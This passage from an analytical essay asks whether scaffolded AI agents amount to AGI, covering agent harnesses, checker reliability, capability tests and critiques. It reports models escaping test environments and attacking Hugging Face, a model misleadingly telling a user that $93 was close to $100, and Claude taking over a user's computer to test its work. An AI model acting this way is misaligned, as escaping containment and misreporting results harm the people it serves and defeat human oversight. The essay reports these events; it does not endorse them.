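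Dividing the work helps with projects too large for one agent to plan and track. The same engineer used three agents with different instructions: a planner that expanded a one-sentence request into a full specification, a generator that built the product, and the evaluator. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. When asked for a program for making retro video games, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 produced one in which the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent team, using the same model, produced a game that the engineer could play, at more than twenty times the cost. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) cut a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. That works when somebody can specify the steps in advance, which is rarely possible when running a department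 or choosing a research topic.

### How a checker changes the odds

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds about a third of the time:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the success rate per step once a checker looks at each one:

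$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,c\,r$$

Here $p$ is the model's own success rate. The checker catches a share $c$ of the errors, and a share $r$ of the repairs work. The checker also wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the correct steps, and a share $b$ of the resulting corrections spoil the step. The first term is the share of steps that start correct and stay correct, and the second is the share that start wrong but that the system catches and repairs.

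Take a checker that catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct step, and allow one retry with the usual 95% chance of success. Then

$$p' = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988, \qquad 0.988^{20} \approx 0.79$$

With the checker, the same model completes the task 79% of the time instead of 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of task length. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the longest task a system completes at a success rate $s$ has $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. At a 50% success rate, the checker raises this from 13 steps to 57.

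These figures depend on generous assumptions, and the result changes a great deal when they fail:

| Checker | Each step succeeds | 20-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors; retry succeeds 95% of the time | 98.8% | 79% |
| The same, but the retry succeeds 57.2% of the time | 97.3% | 58% |
| As in the second row, but also rejects 10% of correct steps and spoils half of those | 94.1% | 29% |

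A retry by the same model is seldom independent of the first attempt, since whatever misled the model once may mislead it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4's code edits in SWE-agent, an early scaffold, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, which is the figure used in the third row. The last row is a hypothetical case in which an overly strict checker leaves the system worse off than having no checker.

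Retrying can also do damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that the scaffold check whether the action has already taken effect before retrying.

Accuracy does not stay constant over a long run either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs in which, after one unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. If the error rate at each step stays the same, positive correlation bunches the errors into fewer runs and leaves more runs free of them. For two steps with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the chance that both succeed is $(1-\epsilon)^2$ plus the covariance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) is therefore wrong to conclude from correlated errors that long tasks must fail faster than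 the simple formula predicts. Long runs do suffer when one mistake makes later ones more frequent and the system cannot recover. In the model that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses, success over a long run depends mainly on the rate of recovery, which a scaffold can improve.

### The claims made for coding agents

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and many programmers who used it in Claude Code, the company's coding scaffold, felt that something had changed. *November Inflection* (2026) attributes the change to the model "coupled with the Claude Code harness". Willison (2026) quotes a programmer who said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

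*Claude Codes*, a collection of reactions from around the start of 2026, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as believing "that opus 4.5 in claude code is basically AGI". Ball was describing the model and its scaffold together. Tired of Claude taking over his computer to test its work, he told it to set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer), which it then used whenever it needed to try out a feature.

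Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made the best-known version of the claim in *2026: This is AGI*. They define AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which in their view takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Training on text supplied the knowledge, and models that work through a problem before answering supplied the reasoning. They think iteration arrived when Claude Code and similar agents became able to work for long stretches, find their own mistakes and decide what to do next. They conclude that such "long-horizon" agents are "functionally AGI".

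Grady and Huang's main example is an agent that a founder asks to find someone to run relations with software developers. It searches job titles, finds that they reveal little, turns to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following online, rules out two of the last three candidates and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes. The search is plausible and illustrates well what a loop with tools can do, but Grady and Huang do not report whether the candidate was any good or even replied. They write that agents "still fail" and that current ones can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, yet they describe generally intelligent people as working for hours. Their definition also does not specify a level of performance or a range of tasks. They say openly that they are investors offering a "functional" definition, and their essay urges company founders to build on agents,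 so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), an interview at a Sequoia event in April, OpenAI's president was asked about Sequoia's essay and put progress at "about 80% of the way there". He described an engineer who gave a model a design for a complicated piece of software and went to bed. By morning the model had built the software, found that it was slow, measured where the time went and revised it several times. A model needs a scaffold to do each of these things.

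*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are "minimum viable AGI". Its author lists four abilities he would have required of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to attempt most human tasks. He considers the first three met and attributes the gaps in the fourth more to harnesses than to models. One commenter preferred to call AGI "latent", meaning that a sufficiently advanced harness around current models would produce a good enough version without fundamentally new technology. This claim is weaker than Ball's because it relies on a harness that does not exist yet and cannot be tested, while Ball was describing a product he used every day.

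Other commenters objected that the models' competence drops sharply outside coding, and that notes and summaries are a poor substitute for learning on the job. The consultancy Forrester later made a similar concession about newer models. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable "in the right harness" as AGI at the lowest of its stages, but says these systems do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague does.

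Coding makes scaffolded models look more capable than they would elsewhere because code is easy to check, and even in coding the human user has often done the checking. *Claude Codes* includes an account by Noam Brown, whose doctoral research was on poker programs, of having AI agents write software to calculate poker strategy. He asked Claude Code what a player would lose on average by always folding with $100 in the pot, and the program gave $93. When Brown called this strange, the model assured him that $93 was close to $100. The program had a bug. Brown thought few people without his expertise could have got the software working, although the agents had helped him work much faster. A system that depends on an expert to notice such errors falls short of the "highly autonomous" one in OpenAI's definition.

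### Notebooks and instruments

People also do badly at many tasks without their equipment. An accountant uses a spreadsheet and a surveyor uses instruments, and we still credit them with the work. Clark and Chalmers (1998) defended this habit in *The extended mind*, arguing that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit.

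Clark and Chalmers's other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address there, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They say four features make his case clear: he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted it at some time in the past, though they regard the fourth as debatable.

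An agent's notes file can have the same features. The scaffold can load it into the model's context at the start of every session, and the model usually acts on it without checking it. If the model wrote the notes itself, the file also has something like the fourth feature. A long archive that the agent seldom searches or a summary that has lost needed detail fits the description less well.

Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that the real mind is only the portable core, the "Naked Mind" that a person can bring to any problem, and that everything else is an add-on because it is so easy to remove. The same objection applies directly to scaffolds. They grant that the core is interesting in its own right, but argue that *reliable* coupling matters more, so a calculator that is always there when needed is part of the equipment a person thinks with. By that standard, a scaffold that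 comes with a product and runs every time has a much stronger claim to be part of the system than one that specialists build for a single demonstration.

The analogy is limited because Otto has a mind before he picks up the notebook, and the argument extends that mind to include the notebook. It doesn't show that joining a notebook to something without general intelligence would produce general intelligence. Someone who denies that the model has general intelligence can accept Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto and still reject the conclusion about Claude Code. This matters less if general intelligence is defined by tasks, since the question is then what the model and its scaffolding can do together.

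### Whether the programmer supplies the intelligence

Another objection is that the intelligence perhaps belongs to the people who write the scaffolds, as it would belong to whoever wrote Blockhead's table of replies. How far this is right depends on what they have written. The loop in Codex passes requests to tools and results back to the model, and contains nothing about postage, poker or any other subject. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) adds that a harness need not be tied to a particular model. A programmer who writes such a loop has not thereby solved the user's problem.

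The human contribution has also shrunk in places as models have improved. The Anthropic engineer wrote that each part of a harness rests on an assumption that the model cannot do something alone, and some of those assumptions stopped being true within months. Resets became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the building work into small stages and no longer needed the evaluator for tasks the model now did reliably alone. If those parts had supplied the intelligence, removing them should have made the results worse.

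Models have also begun to write scaffolding. Ball's virtual machine is a small example. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, reported in *Claude Codes* that she gave Claude Code a description of a system for coordinating agents, and that in an hour it generated an imperfect version of what her team had built the previous year. Guo and colleagues survey methods that automatically search for better harnesses, and describe training that moves planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) treats the harness as part of the agent's effective behaviour rather than a neutral wrapper, because developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop.

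The objection is much stronger when a scaffold contains knowledge of the task. Anthropic's engineer wrote the evaluator's standards for visual design, gave it worked examples of scoring, and spent several rounds reading its logs and changing its instructions where its judgments differed from the engineer's. The finished websites therefore partly reflected the engineer's taste. To count as general, the system would have to do comparable work in fields where nobody had prepared it this way.

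## The case that no current system qualifies

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for general ability by testing the abilities that most jobs draw on, such as remembering yesterday's instructions, instead of testing the jobs one by one. They scored GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, at 57%, where 100% would mean AGI. Their paper makes the most detailed case that AGI had not arrived, but the models it covers are now more than a year old.

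### Ten abilities of an educated adult

The test takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. The theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who easily remember lists of words also easily remember stories, researchers infer that both tests draw on a shared ability. More than a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy with three layers (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). General intelligence is at the top, and reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Broad abilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as repeating a short sequence of digits, are at the bottom.

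Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and divided those points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from being told which choices were right.

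| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
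| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or draw circles with a mouse quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

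The test is a set of task descriptions that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, with the best questions available at the time. Because the questions are not fixed, it is harder for a company to raise its score by training on them, but graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, so the model might have scored higher with other settings.

GPT-5 scored zero on parts of several abilities. It got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, none for visual reasoning, and none for judging rhythm or music. It also scored zero on seven of the ten speed tests, partly because it handled images and sound slowly. But long-term memory storage was the only one of the ten abilities in which it earned no points. The tasks for that ability include recalling a person's name the day after meeting her and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in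 the week. GPT-5's network did not change as people used it, so each new session began with the same knowledge as the last. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and warn that it would severely limit even a system that scored 90% overall. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total.

Fourati objects that a simple average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages in which $s_i$ is the score for one ability, as a fraction of its maximum, and $n$ is the number of abilities:

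$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the weakest scores count for more, and at $p = 0$ the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ scores, replaces the formula. Fourati averages the results for $p$ between −1 and 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5, using the 58% total from an earlier version of the scores.

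The figure of 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one in a million. For the scores in the table, that gives a geometric mean of about 15%, but replacing the zero with one in a hundred gives about 39%. Fourati also considers a rise in GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30%, which would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 60% but the geometric mean to about 54%. His method is therefore more useful for showing how much of the case against GPT-5 depends on memory than for measuring the distance to AGI.

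How people would score is also unclear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for drawing on a century of test construction and for specifying whom a machine must match. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a university degree. Many educated adults have forgotten their calculus and would lose some points. A blind adult would lose most of the points for vision, yet few people would deny that she has general intelligence. A score below 100% therefore shows that a system falls short of this definition of AGI, but not that it lacks general intelligence.

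### What newer models might score

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) suggests where newer models could have gained points. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Laura Hiscott judged how hard each of GPT-5's weaknesses would be to fix. They expected ordinary engineering to fix all of them except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first models that reason step by step.

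Their evidence for vision was that models were improving quickly and that some apparent failures of reasoning were failures to see. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On visual puzzles from an intelligence test, leading models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but better than most when given a written description of the same puzzles. Video was harder for models, which did only slightly better than chance when asked whether the events in a clip were physically possible.

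Later results fit the forecast in two areas. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* includes a test of spatial working memory in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 on an easier version and 0.96 on a harder one, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.73 and 0.48.

The other area is adaptation. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player must work out hidden rules from what happens, as in the card-sorting task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Only months later, GPT-6 Astra scored above 60%. Once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected an AI to need far more exploration than a person even when it solved a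 game.

Astra would therefore probably beat GPT-5's 57%, though only running the tests would show by how much. If it still earned nothing for memory storage, it could not score above 90%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he reshared the article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast. So even a co-author who considers the remaining problems tractable thinks AGI is probably years away.

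### Whether a workaround counts as an ability

Many scaffolds are meant to make up for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". They call them "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the long context window. A model with a large window can take in an entire software project at once and answer questions about it, which looks like familiarity with the project. But it has to read everything again for each new session. They say this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

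The other example is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two problems. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, which is why it invents facts, and it has no growing record of its own experience. A search can find the date of a battle, but it can't find why a particular customer was upset last month unless someone wrote that down.

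This argument seriously challenges the claim that a model with notes and files has reached AGI, but it does not rule the claim out. Most of the memory tasks test only the result, so a scaffold that saves a family's grocery list could pass the test of recalling it. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that long-term memory might take the form of an added module that keeps adjusting the network's weights, so they do not object to all added parts. Tasks that require the system to remember without a reminder are harder for a scaffold. In one, it must apply a user's preferences and corrections consistently over time. A notes file helps with this only if the software loads the right note at the right moment and the model acts on it.

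### Google DeepMind's alternative

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed another way to compare machines with people. They say earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their method covers ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking, including knowing when one does not know the answer), executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving, and social cognition.

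| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the abilities | The theory behind most intelligence tests | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Questions | Task descriptions that anyone can use | Preferably secret questions, with an independent audit |
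| Result | One total and ten scores | A position relative to people on each ability |
| Systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None; the examples are hypothetical |

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then measuring what share of the people each system outperforms on each ability. They would also report the uncertainty of each result, since a system's performance can vary widely when it repeats a task. They believe that a system below the human median on even one ability would probably struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median on all ten abilities would do well in many settings.

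If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them, because $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but many people would still fall below the median on at least one. Beating the median on all ten is therefore strong evidence of generality, but too strict as a minimum requirement for general intelligence.

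The two groups also disagree about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues judge the whole system and want to measure how well it keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses. A working notes file would therefore count as memory, and a weakness that a scaffold reliably fixes would no longer be a weakness of the system.

Nobody can yet use this framework to determine whether a particular system has reached AGI. Burnell and colleagues found that existing tests had large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many good tests were public, so models may have seen the questions in training. They are working with academics on new tests.

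### High scores and general ability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object more broadly that high scores show success on particular tasks under controlled conditions, whereas AGI has traditionally meant flexible and reliable performance under conditions nobody has prepared for. Companies have strong financial reasons to train models on material that resembles the tests, so a model can improve its scores without becoming equally useful elsewhere. The article cites a study of medical models that kept answering correctly when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Such models may have learned patterns in the test instead of medicine.

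Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found a similar gap. Models that did better on puzzle tests of intelligence did not reliably do better in people's preferences between chatbots or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. They propose measuring how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty:

$$\psi_M(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_M(t) \mid h(t) = h\right]$$

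Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, $h(t)$ is the task's difficulty, and $\psi_M(h)$ is the model's average result on tasks of difficulty $h$. Suppose two models each complete 70 out of 100 tasks. One fails only the 30 hardest, while the other fails 30 random tasks, both easy and hard. A benchmark that reports a single percentage would give them the same score, even though only the first can be trusted with easy tasks.

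Dhar and colleagues define generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. This does not work as a measure on its own, because a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond it scores eight times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. The curve itself is more informative, and it would also help to test the complaint that models make unpredictable errors.

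Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Few would conclude that pigeons think about photographs as we do. The article also describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the prompt pointed out the uncertainty.

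The news study is good evidence that those models handled uncertainty badly, but weaker evidence that behaviour cannot reveal how a system thinks, because the researchers discovered the problem by looking at the models' behaviour. The difference was not visible in the verdicts alone, but a test that also scored confidence would expose it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also appeal to older definitions, but the one they cite, Legg and Hutter's, depends entirely on the rewards an agent obtains, regardless of the process that produces them.

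Their economic evidence is also less direct than their evidence about reliability. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Both depend on how companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Marcus himself co-wrote the educated-adult definition, which deliberately separates AGI from economic effects.

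The article's argument about mathematics has held up worst. By early 2026 language models had solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that these results mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In September, OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proof concerning that problem. However, as AGI Society points out, the model behind the proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used to formalise and verify it. The disclosure is relevant to what OpenAI's models can do as a group, but it can't be added to Astra's own results to show that a single system is general.

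### World models and novelty after GPT-6 Astra

Marcus has long argued that language models lack *world models*, internal representations of how things work that let a system predict what will happen next. When GPT-5 came out, he cited its trouble following the rules of chess as an example. A model trained on thousands of chess books may still suggest an illegal move if it does not keep track of the board. He still described this lack of world models as a basic problem with language models in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

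Marcus changed his assessment nine months later. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of Astra's release, he said that the system was impressive and "explicitly creates" symbolic world models. In one ARC Prize game, for example, Astra used its own compact notation to write down the level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, then recorded which control performed which operation. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses explicit symbols, and called the result "extraordinarily vindicating".

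Marcus's concession is useful evidence because, as a critic, he had every reason to look for flaws. The blanket claim that no language model builds a world model is no longer tenable, even for its best-known advocate. But neither Marcus nor ARC Prize concluded that Astra was AGI. Marcus called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question", because a model might represent a small game accurately and still lose track of a messy real-world situation. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works and had given early access to enthusiasts but not to sceptics.

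Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check, and OpenAI's own figures fit that expectation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, while AGI Society lists the model's score on AutomationBench as 41.4%. The tests differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove him right, but a very high score in one field does not guarantee a similar one in another.

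Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by turning from the definition he helped write to ten tasks from a bet, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because anyone who keeps choosing harder tests can deny AGI indefinitely. But Marcus didn't need harder tests to reject the claim about Astra, because nobody had shown that it met the earlier definition either.

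Astra's results weaken the objection that models fail when they meet something new, but do less to answer the objection that models are unreliable. According to Huxiu's commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Astra can handle 12-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80%. Huxiu also argues that people would stop disagreeing if AGI had arrived, but people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing about any system.

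### Persistent goals

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also say that language models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set tasks, judge results and correct mistakes. Part of this objection has weakened. Huxiu describes Astra as working on its own for several days on jobs that combine several occupations, so a system can now pursue a goal well beyond a single conversation. In areas such as programming, automatic tests can also do some of the checking people used to do.

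Users still choose the goal in these examples, which counts against Astra only if AGI requires autonomy. Under the educated-adult definition, a system can earn one point for planning how to reach a goal, none for choosing one, and ten for long-term memory storage.

### Learning on the job

*Continual learning* is the ability to keep learning while in use. In *Continual Learning*, an AI researcher who blogs as chrhenning describes a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. He argues that context windows and retrieval give only an illusion of memory, because information disappears once the window is full.

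This is too pessimistic about current scaffolds. The robot's software could keep a list of watered plants, as some coding agents keep a complete log outside the context window. But knowing which plants had water is different from becoming a better gardener. Burnell and colleagues list *procedural learning*, the ability to acquire skills through practice, separately from memory for facts and events, and note that people can have one without the other. A patient who cannot remember new facts may still improve at a task with practice.

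Scaffolds are good at storing facts, instructions and finished programs for the model to reuse, but they are less suited to storing judgment that nobody can easily write down. An insurance worker who has handled a thousand claims may notice that something is wrong with the next one before she can say why. A model that has handled as many claims benefits only from what its notes contain.

Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and invents a notation for them, but Huxiu reports that it then discards the notation and can't build on it in later tasks. A person who invented a good shorthand for one game would probably try it on the next. Burnell and colleagues write that robust systems should be able to learn and *retain* new skills over time, so this would be a weakness under their framework too, even though they accept external memory.

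The lack of continual learning is the objection that newer models have done least to address. Khoja and Hiscott thought it was the only gap in GPT-5's profile that would need a breakthrough, although they expected one to come without a complete change in how researchers build AI. A direct test would place a system and a new employee in the same job for several months, give both the same feedback, and compare how much each improved.

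## The case that there is no line to cross

Even if a system learned a job as well as a new employee would, people could still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Some critics think there is no definite threshold for a system to cross, so there is none that anyone could have missed. Some of them say that the term has no usable meaning, others that AGI would not suddenly change the world, and others that a system can be general only relative to a particular set of tasks.

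### A term that suits its users

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the term itself, calling it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They point out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a figure of $100 billion in profit. In their view, most definitions suit the finances of the companies that offer them. They also argue that the term encourages politicians to expect a text-predicting program to fix homelessness or the climate, and that it helped to justify a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US.

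This is a good reason to distrust announcements of AGI, but a company can also profit from a true claim. The $100 billion test isn't vague, but it measures sales as well as ability, so a system its makers gave away would fail it. The writer Jasmine Sun compares many definitions in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* and reaches the milder conclusion that AGI works better as an aspiration for researchers than as a technical milestone.

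Sam Altman has dismissed the term too, though his company has used it more than any other. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that in January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels of progress. That August, he said it was not "a super-useful term" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). His strongest remark comes from the least reliable of these sources, a post on an AI-written blog. The post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), quotes him as telling an unnamed podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term". Days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era", although he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

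Altman's dismissals are weak evidence that the term is empty, because he also uses it to make predictions. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that in July 2026 Altman said AGI was very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He must have had some definition in mind to place a model near that threshold.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubts that there will be an AGI moment, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026), because AI's abilities are jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A system could already be dangerous in one respect while failing at something easy, so he wants scientists to test for specific abilities and risks. Bengio also helped write the educated-adult definition, which reports ten separate scores, so he evidently thinks that people can measure the separate abilities even if the total means little.

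### No break in the effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study exaggerated claims about AI, accept that a system might meet some definition of AGI but deny that much would follow. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss the explosion and because the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

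Their example is an improved version of o3, a model OpenAI released that spring and had trained to search the web and use tools while reasoning. Such a system would play chess better than any person, because it could download and run a chess program. It might do well enough on other tasks to meet several definitions of AGI. But it could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and they think it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

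They also expect the economic effects to be gradual. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and that growth was important because it continued for decades. As machines took over some tasks, people would move to others, so the work that counts as "most economically valuable work" would keep changing.

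On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks, from *power*, the ability to change the environment. An AI system needs only capability to prove a theorem, but it also needs permission to order materials or direct an experiment. Because people decide what permissions to give, Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which humans must lose control.

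That last step is doubtful, because a capable system may take power that nobody gave it. Hermes reports that in the summer of 2026 unreleased models broke out of their test environments during training and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But a system can have the hacking skill this required without being general, so the attack does not make AGI the important threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI that improves itself could cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of it. But they similarly note that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close without being AGI.

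Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about effects, a line can exist without anything happening when someone crosses it. A marathon has an exact halfway point, though runners feel no different just after passing it. To show that AGI has no such point, they need a separate argument about how AGI is defined. They say that definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to test because researchers struggle to observe those workings. Definitions based on benchmarks are easy to test, but developers can train for the benchmarks. Definitions based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depend partly on what people let a system do, such as run medical experiments on patients.

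A system might be able to do a job that nobody lets it do, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no laboratory can imitate the messiness of real work well enough to prove this, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. A system released today might therefore turn out to have been the first AGI, although nobody could know it yet. Brockman similarly suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to around Astra's release. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that recognition to take decades.

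### General at which tasks

Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that she dislikes the term AGI partly because it assumes that humans have general intelligence. In her view, people have specific kinds of intelligence that suit the environments they live in. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns a similar idea into mathematics by writing the claim that an agent is AGI as

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

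Here $A$ is the agent and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of possible tasks. The *task distribution* $\mu$ is the mix, or how often each task comes up. $\Pi$ is the method of scoring, and $B$ is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The agent must satisfy nine conditions, which include breadth, learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, and judging its own chances of success. The condition for breadth is

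$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

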